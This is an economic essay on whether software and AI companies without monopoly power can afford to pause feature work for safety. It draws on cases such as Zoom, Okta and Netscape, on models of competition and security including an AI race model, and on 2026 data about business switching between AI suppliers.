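| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Customers with more than 10 employees, at the end |
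|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2020 | $328.2 million | 169% | 265,400 |
| May to July 2020 | $663.5 million | 355% | 370,200 |
| February to April 2021 | $956.2 million | 191% | 497,000 |

#### How much the pandemic explains

The pandemic explains nearly all of this growth, as Zoom said in its filing. The figures therefore cannot show that the freeze lost Zoom little business, because they don't include customers who never signed up. Zoom might have grown faster if its engineers had been working on features, and some of the people who tried Meet in May might have stayed with it.

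Zoom's accounts show that it could have afforded the freeze without the surge in users. On 31 January 2020, before most of the new users arrived, it held $855 million in cash and securities. Its total costs in the next quarter, already increased by the pandemic, were $305 million. At that rate the money would have lasted more than eight months with no revenue. Research and development cost only $26 million that quarter, so W, the labour cost, was small. Zoom did not need a monopoly to build this reserve, since $543 million of it came from its stock-market listing in April 2019.

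The pandemic matters much more for K, the loss from departing customers, because new customers were arriving faster than old ones could leave. But it also made the freeze riskier, because millions of people were choosing a video service for the first time, and a company that stops adding features while a market forms may never recover its position. Zoom's customers could also leave more easily than Microsoft's, because many of them paid by the month. In June, Zoom cited this when it warned investors to expect more cancellations later in the year. Even so, by April 2021 it had 87 percent more customers with over ten employees than a year earlier.

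Zoom more likely succeeded because the freeze withheld little that its customers wanted. The schools that had left were asking for safer meetings, and the engineers spent the 90 days working on that. Zoom could also deliver the fixes over the internet within weeks, far sooner than many of Microsoft's customers had received theirs. In the terms used for Microsoft, Zoom's freeze may well have reduced K.

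Zoom is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only a monopolist can stop feature work for two or three months. It is weaker evidence about a market that isn't growing, where every customer a rival gains comes from the pausing company.

### Okta and SolarWinds after their breaches

Two other software companies slowed or stopped feature work without the help of a pandemic. Okta, which competes with Microsoft and others, sells systems that employees use to log in to their companies' programs. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into its customer-support system. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Okta first thought the breach affected 1 percent of the customers using that system, then found that it affected all of them.

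Todd McKinnon, Okta's chief executive, told investors on 29 November that for the next 90 days no project or area of product development would matter more than security. Okta would delay by about 90 days the products and features it had presented the month before, except Okta Privileged Access, which was to go on sale that week (AllMind, *OKTA Q3 2024 Earnings Call*). This measure was milder than Zoom's and mainly delayed releases.

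On the same call, Okta reported 21 percent revenue growth and raised its forecast for the year, according to MarketBeat's *Okta Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Fred Havemeyer, who covers Okta for the bank Macquarie, called the delay much-needed in CRN's *Okta’s 90-Day Delay On Product Releases Is A ‘Critical’ Step*. If investors agreed with him, the pause did not raise F, the extra cost of financing.

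Two full quarters after the attack, McKinnon said that its effect was hard to quantify but that the company's analysis suggested "minimal impact on our financial results", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Revenue growth later slowed to 12 percent in the quarter to April 2025, and McKinnon warned of a difficult economy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Okta shares drop as CEO warns of cautious customer sentiment* (2025). The 90-day delay is unlikely to have caused a slowdown more than a year later, though the breach itself may have contributed.

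In December 2020, news broke that hackers had compromised Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks, and used it to get into several federal departments. The US government suspected the hackers of working for Russia. Tim Brown, the company's security chief, later told ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, "We stopped development for six months". But in its notice to customers, SolarWinds promised only to put security improvements ahead of feature development throughout 2021, which is less than stopping. Brown may have been describing the most intense part of that year, or simplifying.

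SolarWinds's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told Fortune (2021) that the changes to software development and related work had raised the company's expenses by 10 to 15 percent. That cost is ongoing and, relative to the company's size, much larger than the cost of Microsoft's stand-down. SolarWinds survived, and Snider (2024) described it as standing on solid financial ground four years after the attack. If Brown's account is accurate, SolarWinds is the hardest test of the monopoly claim, because it stopped for three times as long as Microsoft and its customers had an excellent reason to leave.

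Customers of Zoom, Okta and SolarWinds already knew about the failures when the companies paused feature work. Some would also have left if the companies had carried on as before, so a large part of K would have arisen without a pause. A company that stops because of a problem only its own engineers have seen cannot assume it would have lost customers anyway, because its customers notice the missing features and may never learn what the pause protected them from.

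### LinkedIn's two months without new features

LinkedIn, by contrast, stopped feature work to rebuild its underlying systems. Its top engineer, Kevin Scott, froze new features in November 2011 (*Inside the Coding Freeze That Saved LinkedIn*, 2013). The company's shares had more than doubled on their first day of trading that May, but its engineers had spent the months since then barely keeping the site running.

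Scott recalled telling management that LinkedIn, newly listed and with the whole world watching, would deliver nothing new for two months. "It was a scary thing," he said, in a passage that IT Revolution quotes. *LinkedIn Turns 20. Its Next Career Move* gives a slightly shorter time. It reports that Shroff, the engineer LinkedIn asked to fix the problem, wanted 30 people for six months, and his superior gave him 300 people for six weeks. LinkedIn apparently accepted two and a half times the labour, 450 person-months instead of 180, to finish in a quarter of the time.

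The new systems checked code automatically, so engineers could put features on the site without waiting weeks. By April 2013 the stock market valued LinkedIn at about $18 billion, twice its value when it listed. The halt shows that a young public company can stop feature work without worrying its investors for long. But the halt was worthwhile partly because it sped up later feature work, which a security review may not do.

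LinkedIn also had strong protection from competitors. It had passed 100 million members in March 2011, according to a timeline by Brikman (2014), one of its engineers. People joined because their colleagues and recruiters were already there, and a member who left for another site would have lost those contacts. This resembles the applications barrier that protected Windows, so LinkedIn's experience is weak evidence about a company whose customers can leave easily.

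### Netscape's rewrite

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, is the usual example of the danger of stopping feature work. Its version 6.0 reached public testing in April 2000, almost three years after version 4.0, with no version 5.0 in between. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, Spolsky (2000) blamed the delay on the company's decision to rewrite the browser from scratch, which he called the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. He argued that old code looks untidy partly because it contains years of small repairs, and that a company that throws it away gives its competitors two or three years to get ahead.

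Netscape's programmers replaced their old code because they thought it was too messy to build on, whereas Microsoft's engineers in 2002 reviewed and repaired their existing code. Spolsky's argument did not involve security. Slashdot's *Lessons From Six Software Rewrite Stories* summarises a later reply by Herb Caudill, who concluded from six cases that a company has options besides keeping its old code or throwing it away.

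The rewrite also cannot have started Netscape's decline, because it began in 1998. Judge Jackson found in the Microsoft case that Netscape's share of browser use had already fallen from above 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997. Microsoft was giving its browser away with Windows and using its contracts with PC makers and internet providers to keep Netscape's off new machines. The appeals court held much of this conduct illegal. By November 1998 Netscape had agreed to sell itself to AOL. The rewrite probably made matters worse, since Netscape had no major new version to win users back for almost three years, but Spolsky offers no figures that separate its effect from Microsoft's.

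Netscape's history suggests that a company without a monopoly may well survive a pause of three months but not one of three years. Netscape's gap between major versions was about twelve times as long as Zoom's freeze. Its large market share also did little to protect it, because although it had once had over 80 percent of users, they could switch browsers very easily.

### Pauses that nobody remembers

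Successful cases are easier to find than failures. Executives of companies that survived give interviews about their pauses, and journalists write about the freeze that saved a company. If a company paused for security and then collapsed, people would more likely blame the breach or a stronger rival, and might never mention the pause. If 20 companies paused and half of them failed as a result, a record that included all ten successes but only one of the failures would show a survival rate of 91 percent instead of 50.

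Managers are also unlikely to stop feature work if they expect to lose their customers, so companies with growing sales and money in the bank are probably overrepresented in these cases. Despite both problems, the cases show that a company doesn't need a monopoly to pause successfully, but they can't be used to estimate how often such a pause would succeed.

| Company | Market position | Length of halt | Sales continued? | Outcome |
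|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Near-monopoly on PCs, about half of new server licences | About two months | Yes | Later server release, but a larger share of server sales |
| Zoom, 2020 | Strong rivals, customers free to leave | 90 days | Yes | Rapid growth, mostly due to the pandemic |
| Okta, 2023 | Strong rivals | Launches delayed about 90 days | Yes | "Minimal" financial effect by its own account; slower growth later |
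| SolarWinds, 2021 | Rivals, and customers with reason to leave | Six months, according to its security chief | Yes | Financially solid in 2024, after a lasting rise in expenses |
| LinkedIn, 2011 | Strong network effects | Six weeks to two months | Yes | Faster releases; market value doubled by 2013 |
| Netscape, 1998–2000 | Large but falling share, users free to leave | Almost three years between major versions | The old version stayed available | Lost its market, but the decline began before the rewrite |

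## How competition changes spending on safety

Zoom's customers could leave more easily than Microsoft's, so Zoom risked more both by pausing and by leaving its product unsafe. Market power lowers both the cost of customers leaving because of a pause (K) and the loss that the pause avoids (B).

Which effect is larger depends on how customers react. Let V be the value of all the company's customers, and m the share of them who are free to leave. If a pause would drive away a fraction k of those free customers, then K = mkV. Suppose a security failure would drive away a fraction f of them, and the pause makes a failure less likely by q. The pause then saves mqfV in customers, which is part of B. The net effect on the company is

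mV(qf − k)

A company whose customers are freer to leave has more reason to pause if qf is larger than k, the share of free customers the pause itself would drive away, and less reason if qf is smaller. Suppose a failure would drive away 20 percent of the free customers and a pause would cut the chance of failure by ten percentage points, so that qf is 2 percent. Competition would then encourage a pause that drove away 1 percent of the free customers and discourage one that drove away 5 percent. A perfect monopolist's customers can't leave, so m is zero and the company weighs the cost of the pause only against other losses, such as repairs, lawsuits and fines.

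### Why software companies shipped first

A few months before the stand-down, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. One company tends to dominate a software market because users benefit from choosing what others use and find it hard to switch, so entering early is a big advantage.

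Anderson used this to explain the so-called Microsoft philosophy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it perfectly rational in such a market, though cynics blamed a moral failing in Gates. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside programmers a new platform needs. Anderson thought this was why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why application programmers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT.

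While a market is forming, k is very large, and once one company has won, m is small, so a company in such a market has little reason to put security first at either stage. Microsoft had long since won the desktop by 2002, but it probably stopped that year partly because of .NET, whose customers could still choose something else.

Even customers who are free to leave may not react to poor security, because they can't see it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thought the same happened with security products, even in fairly competitive markets. A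 company that spends more on security than its rivals can't charge extra for it if buyers can't tell the difference.

The law can raise B without any change in competition. In the United States, a bank had to prove its case when a customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and Anderson found that the banks there became careless until they suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Customers could presumably change banks in all four countries, so the difference was who paid when security failed.

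Liability matters most when a failure harms people other than the supplier and its customers. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian on attackers who take over many home computers and use them to flood a website. A user might happily spend $100 to protect his own machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop others from using it against Amazon. Even if he can easily change supplier, he will not do so over harm to strangers.

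### What a monopolist has reason to supply

A monopolist does not always neglect quality. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains that a monopolist deciding whether to improve a product considers the customers who might otherwise not buy it, because their reaction limits how much more it can charge. The price does not reflect how much the improvement is worth to customers who would have bought anyway.

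Suppose a company has 100 customers, charges them all the same price and wants to keep them all. Ninety would buy in any case, and ten are wavering. Better security would cost the company $1,000. If the improvement is worth $30 to each committed customer but only $5 to each wavering one, the company can raise its price by only $5 and collect $500, so it leaves the product as it is, even though the improvement is worth $2,750 to its customers. If the values are reversed, the company can raise its price by $30 and collect $3,000, so it makes the improvement, even though it is worth only $750 to its customers. Windows was probably closer to the first case. A hospital or bank that had built its systems on Windows could lose a lot from a worm, while someone buying a first PC may have cared more about the price and the games.

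*Sell First Fix Later*, a 2006 model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, applies to a software company that can release a product with bugs and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand copies as for a million, so a company with a large market has reason to ship early and repair later. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. By that reasoning, Microsoft's delays could have cost the company little and still been too long for the public, though the result depends on how much harm the bugs do before they are patched.

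In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that a worm could spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws. They also accused Microsoft of tying its applications and operating system together so tightly that customers could not switch to other products and engineers could not secure the software. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. Assuming that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they concluded that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They extrapolated this figure from a rule of thumb and did not test it by counting flaws.

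Geer and colleagues also noticed that Microsoft had begun to delay products for security reasons. They took this as an admission that security flaws threatened the company more than late revenue did, and that it had monopoly power: "they and they alone no longer need to ship on time". They added that Microsoft's new annual-payment contracts, which smoothed its revenue, had come at a convenient time.

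The claim that only a monopolist could have carried out the stand-down goes too far, since Zoom and Okta later delayed features while facing strong rivals. It also fits badly with the admission that security flaws threatened Microsoft's business, because flaws could only do that if someone was able to punish the company for them. Its server customers could, and governments and large companies could at least threaten to. A monopolist with nothing to fear from its customers could have shipped late, but it would have had little reason to spend the extra time on security.

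Some of the reaction concerned the report's publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that many considered an adversary of Microsoft, according to Datamation. The association said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that dependence on one company's software was a security risk but found both the report and the press coverage "strangely unsatisfactory".

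Three years later Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, so that an attack that worked on one machine might fail on the next. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) quotes Geer as feeling "total vindication", although he insisted that the risks remained. Microsoft had made its machines less alike while keeping its market share, which suggests that the dangers of identical machines and of a complacent supplier are at least partly separate. The economist Arrah-Marie Jo also raised doubt about the danger of complacency in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017). Microsoft was still dominant on PCs when the WannaCry malware struck in May 2017, but it had issued a patch for the flaw two months earlier.

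### Whether vendors with rivals patch faster

Patches allow a more direct test of how competition affects security. When several companies' products share a flaw, researchers can compare how long each company takes to fix it. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two pressures on these companies. The first is the disclosure threat. When one vendor releases a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it in products that haven't been fixed. This threat exists even if the vendors sell quite different products. The second pressure comes from customers, who can compare a slow vendor with others that sell similar products.

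The disclosure threat brought a patch forward by about 24 days and competition by 52 days on average. Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10 percent of extra sales. That makes sense, because a patch costs little more to write when it protects more customers. If the effect of sales compounded at that rate, a vendor without rivals would need about seven times the sales to patch as quickly as a vendor with them. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found that both rivals and companies in other markets that share a flaw affect how quickly a vendor patches.

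According to Jo, the data run from 2000 to 2003, which includes the year of the stand-down. The size of the competition effect is strong evidence that f, customers' reaction to poor security, is not zero. But patching is a small, quick task that usually doesn't interrupt the rest of a company's development. Competition can lead a vendor both to patch 52 days sooner and to refuse to stop feature work for 60 days.

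Jo studied 586 web browser flaws that researchers reported to the browsers' publishers between 2007 and 2016. The publishers took an average of 100 days to issue a patch. With one fewer competitor in the market, they issued it about five days sooner. However, publishers whose browser had more than 40 or 50 percent of the market lost some or all of this advantage.

Her model shows how both could be true. Browsers are free, so in the model they compete only on security, and users choose among them in proportion to how secure they are. Some users are loyal and never switch. If L is the loyal share of all users, n the number of publishers, a the revenue per user and φ a measure of how expensive security is, each publisher chooses a security level of

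s = √[(1 − L) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

The formula gives zero security for a monopolist, which gains no users by spending on security because everyone needs a browser. Security is highest with two publishers, because each can win a large share of users from the other, and falls slowly as more publishers split the same users. With five publishers, each provides 80 percent of the two-publisher level, and with ten, 60 percent. Loyal users have a larger effect. If three-quarters of all users never switch, security falls by half, about as much as if the number of publishers had risen from two to fifteen.

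Jo and the earlier team appear to disagree partly because they compared different levels of competition. Jo's data always include at least four browsers, and usually about seven, so she measured the effect of having somewhat more or fewer rivals. The earlier comparison was closer to one between having rivals and having none. In Jo's formula, the first rival matters far more than the fifth.

Her evidence on dominance is thinner than her evidence on the number of rivals. Only about one flaw in eight was in a browser that had at least 40 percent of the market at the time, and the effect of dominance was statistically significant under only one of her two estimation methods. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, which means much of the study is about one company's behavior over ten years. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) repeated the work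 with data from 2009 to 2018 and again found that concentration can speed up patching, though less so when one vendor is too dominant.

She also found that publishers patched about 50 days sooner when the researchers who had reported a flaw made it public on schedule. This apparent effect is ten times that of one competitor, but it is unclear which caused which. Some of the research programmes also publish a flaw once a patch is out, so a fast patch can lead to early publication.

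### Internet Explorer before and after Firefox

Microsoft's Internet Explorer went from a contested product to a dominant one. Microsoft released six major versions between August 1995 and August 2001, most of them while it was competing with Netscape, and then no new major version for five years. By 2003 Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of users, and Microsoft said it would stop offering separate versions and deliver improvements only with Windows. Geer and colleagues complained that year that Microsoft was embedding the browser so deeply in Windows that it was dropping the Macintosh version.

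The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that had grown out of Netscape's code, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. It was free, and Windows users could install it in minutes. Three months later, Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 for existing users of Windows XP at a security conference. Microsoft released it in October 2006.

The five years without a new version were in effect a pause in feature work, which Microsoft could sustain because hardly any users left. But it did not use those years to make the browser safe. When users are unlikely to leave, a company can neglect security as well as features. Microsoft assigned engineers to a new version once users had a convenient alternative.

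Competition from Firefox was only one cause of Microsoft's renewed work on Internet Explorer. Microsoft had meant to release the next version with the long-delayed Windows Vista, and Service Pack 2 for Windows XP had made the browser harder to attack three months before Firefox 1.0 came out. Firefox therefore better explains why Microsoft resumed releasing new versions than why it resumed security work. Even after competition resumed, Jo found that Microsoft took about 25 days longer than Mozilla to patch flaws.

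### A race in which safety costs speed

All of this concerns products that customers can compare while they are in use. Worries about AI developers often assume instead a race in which whoever finishes first wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known version, a mathematical model of several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

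Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and it then avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

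Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that full safety would take ten months longer than no safety, that the leader is two months ahead, and that enmity is 0.5. In the model's units, the lead is 0.2. The leader chooses s = 0.4, which means four months of safety work and a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Why not more? The rival can win only if its own safety is below the leader's by more than 0.2. Against a leader at 0.4, it would have to go below 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the rival has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, and it would prefer that to half of 0.5. The leader therefore goes as far as it can without provoking the rival, which is

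s = lead ÷ e

up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, the leader can spend two months on safety, exactly its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity at 0.2, or with a lead of five months and enmity at 0.5, it can afford full safety. In this model, a leader can always pause for as long as its lead, and for longer if its rival minds losing less.

Leads vary randomly from race to race, so the average risk depends on how far apart the teams tend to be. The table gives the average probability of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium, for three states of knowledge. A larger μ means capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

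| μ | Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In every pair of rows, the risk is higher with more teams, mainly because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. At low enmity, though, adding a team can lower the risk. If μ is 1, enmity is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39.4 to 37.5 percent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions.

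Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information about capabilities adds to the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't. In the table, teams are safest when they know nothing, but more knowledge doesn't always make things worse. When enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer on average than teams that know only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can slow down without losing the race.

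A single team in this model has no competitors, so it chooses full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. It would lose everything in a disaster and gives up nothing by being careful. Jo's monopolist, by contrast, spends nothing on security, because security costs money and it loses no users after a failure.

Suppose a company with no rivals bears a share λ of the harm from a failure, where the total harm is 1, and safety at level s costs it s²/2. Its best choice is s = λ. It chooses full safety if it bears all the harm and 0.2 if it bears a fifth. If it bears none, it chooses zero, as Jo's monopolist does. Removing competition therefore makes a developer careful only to the extent that it expects to suffer from its own failures.

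### What the race model leaves out

Companies seldom compete for a single prize. A developer that releases its next model two months late keeps its current customers for a while, and it can release a better model later. In the race model, enmity is lower when coming second is worth something. The value of second place depends on switching costs and how quickly customers move. If it is worth four-fifths as much as first, enmity, e, is 0.2, and the leader in the example, with its two-month lead, can maintain full safety.

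A model with one winner makes more sense if the first very powerful system gives its owner a lasting advantage. Developers' behavior then depends on whether they believe this, because a developer that expects second place to be worthless will cut corners on safety even if that expectation is wrong.

Another assumption in the model is that each unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit. Some safety work saves part of the effort it takes, as Lipner and Howard said of secure software, though work that only guards against rare failures may not. If faster progress makes up for half of the time spent on safety, each unit of safety reduces progress by only half a unit, and the leader in the example can double its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls from 60 to 20 percent.

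The model leaves out customers' preference for safe products. Adding that preference has the same mathematical effect as reducing how much safety slows a team's progress. If customers value safety enough to make up for half of the lost progress, the risk again falls from 60 to 20 percent. If they value it enough to make up for all of the lost progress, no developer gains by cutting safety, and the race to the bottom disappears. Jo's model is the extreme case, in which security is the only thing that attracts customers.

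In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Customers can reward a careful company if they want safe products and can recognise them, liability law can make a company pay for harm it causes, and regulation can set a minimum standard for everyone. But they thought these incentives might be weak for AI, because buyers may be unable to judge a system's safety, some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and courts and regulators may be slow to understand the technology.

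Their conditions help show where the evidence from software applies. A business that uses an AI model will notice if the model leaks confidential documents or deletes files, and it can switch suppliers. Here f is probably high, and competition should make a developer more careful, as it apparently did with patches. The same business can hardly judge whether a developer has reduced a small chance that its model will attack somebody else's computers. Most of the damage from such an attack would fall on strangers, as with Varian's home computers. Competition then adds to k without adding much to f, unless customers also leave a developer whose model has harmed other people.

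The teams in the race model choose their safety levels once. A real developer can stop for two weeks, see what its rivals do and start again, which limits what it can lose. But rivals can use those two weeks to catch up, particularly if they can copy published methods. In the two-team example, each month the leader loses from its lead cuts the time it can spend on safety by two months. If the teams could agree to slow down together, the lead would stay the same.

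## How quickly customers can leave an AI developer

While a developer pauses, its rivals can catch up technically and win its customers. K, the loss from departing customers, could be much larger than it was for Microsoft, because businesses that buy AI models can leave more easily than PC users could in 2002. In one large sample, at least half of the businesses that pay for AI already pay both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

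### What a customer has to change

Unlike a PC user who left Windows in 2002, a business that changes AI suppliers keeps nearly all of its software. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the business's program exchanges text with it through a programming interface. In the simplest case, an engineer switches suppliers by editing the line of code that names the model. Many companies also send their programs' requests through a gateway, which can direct each one to a different supplier's model. For a new project, changing suppliers can take minutes.

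Replacing the model takes longer in a program that customers or employees already depend on. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports on an October survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the software around it. Among these, 70 percent said the change had needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 percent said more than a month, and 13 percent said almost none. Forty-five percent said their company had either reworked the application because performance dropped or gone back to the old model.

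Switching models takes work because engineers fit their instructions, tools and tests to the model they start with, and another model may behave differently. Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. PayPal found that it had to repeat fine-tuning with every new model and decided to do less of it.

The survey question, as Marshall describes it, would also cover a move between two models from the same supplier, so a customer that stays with its supplier can still need weeks of work to upgrade. Some customers may not mind if the next model is late, like the server managers who were in no hurry to replace Windows 2000.

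Customers who build agents on a supplier's own tools lose more by switching. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a file and then calling another program. Software has to set the order of the steps, what each agent may access and what happens if a step fails. A company that relies on its supplier's platform for this software has to rebuild it when it changes supplier.

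The agents that companies build on OpenAI's platform are the closest thing in AI to the applications barrier that protected Windows, but they are a weaker barrier. Windows users were tied to programs that thousands of other people had written, while these companies are tied mainly to what they have built themselves. A rival can therefore win them over one at a time, for instance by helping each one move.

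In VentureBeat's August survey, OpenAI's users were the most likely to call its agent platform their primary one. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform did so, compared with 17 of the 45 (38 percent) using Anthropic's. By this measure, Anthropic's customers were less committed, though 36 companies were considering adopting, adding or switching to Anthropic's platform within a year.

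The survey does not reliably show which platform is most popular overall. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, as the sample changed from month to month. The 169 respondents in August had chosen to take part, and most of them worked at mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The gap between 69 and 38 percent is probably too wide to be due to chance, but it comes from only one month's survey.

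Consumers can switch most easily because they can just open another app, although they may leave behind old conversations and settings. There is little good evidence on how many switch. Derivinate's *The Great AI Fragmentation* (2026) cites figures from Apptopia, which tracks app use, showing that ChatGPT's market share fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later. Because the market was growing, this drop does not show that people left. OpenAI has since claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

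Contracts protect AI developers less than they protected Microsoft, whose business customers signed up for several years at a time. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the payments company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, asked businesses that had seen AI contracts about the terms. He concluded that the contracts were not very restrictive and that customers had the stronger negotiating position. Customers who pay by use can also stop spending without cancelling anything, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges rather than flat subscriptions. Freedom Bunker, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that these charges brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

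### Who pays which developer

Ramp issues company credit cards and pays bills, so it can count how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Its sample included more than 70,000 American businesses in the summer, and Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* gives a total of more than 85,000 customers. These customers are more likely to be fast-growing technology firms than American businesses in general are. The count leaves out free tools, employees' personal accounts and large companies that manage their spending elsewhere. Ramp also sells a gateway that routes each request to the cheapest suitable model, so it has a commercial interest in easy switching, though this should not affect a count of bills.

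The table gives Ramp's monthly figures from June through October. The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which appeared in November.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
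| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and has stayed ahead. Several news reports in August described OpenAI as gaining, based on growth and spending. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported that OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter while Anthropic still had more paying businesses. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, described a shift in spending.

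OpenAI's gains in spending continued into September. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that in the middle of that month, Ramp's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December. By the end of the week, Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. In October, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI's share stayed level, but spending on OpenAI grew by 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic by only 0.5 percent. Headlines about OpenAI's progress in August and Anthropic's lead in November can therefore both be right.

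A German investor page, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), reports a much wider gap in spending for the week to 15 November, with 58.7 percent for Anthropic and 37.2 percent for OpenAI, and attributes the figures to Ramp. That gap is hard to reconcile with a narrow lead in September and slower growth in October. Anthropic's release of a new model that month may explain some of the difference, but a single week of data from a secondary source is weak evidence.

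Ramp has also revised its older figures. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* originally put OpenAI's share of businesses at 35.8 percent and Anthropic's at 14.3 percent in October 2025. Freedom Bunker quotes the revised figures for that month, 40.6 and 16.6 percent. On the revised figures, Anthropic's share almost tripled in a year while OpenAI's did not change. Most of Anthropic's growth in the sample apparently came from businesses that kept paying OpenAI or had not paid for AI before.

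In the October sample, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and paying OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses pay for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore pay both, which is about half of those that pay for AI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found a similar overlap in the spring, when 52 percent of the businesses that used either developer used both. These businesses can shift their spending without opening a new account.

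Customers who had mostly left a developer would still count as its paying customers, so the number of payers is a poor measure of K. Spending is a better measure, and it is very concentrated. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in his data. Those businesses are mainly technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital, and probably include many of the customers best able to switch. If they moved an eighth of their spending to a rival, the developer would lose a tenth of its revenue.

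### How fast spending moves

The largest recorded shift is in data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Among some 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from about three-quarters at the start of 2026 to roughly half in September, according to Hindustan Times. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young AI companies, with some older technology firms and large enterprises. They chose a service designed for changing models, so they are likely to switch faster than other buyers.

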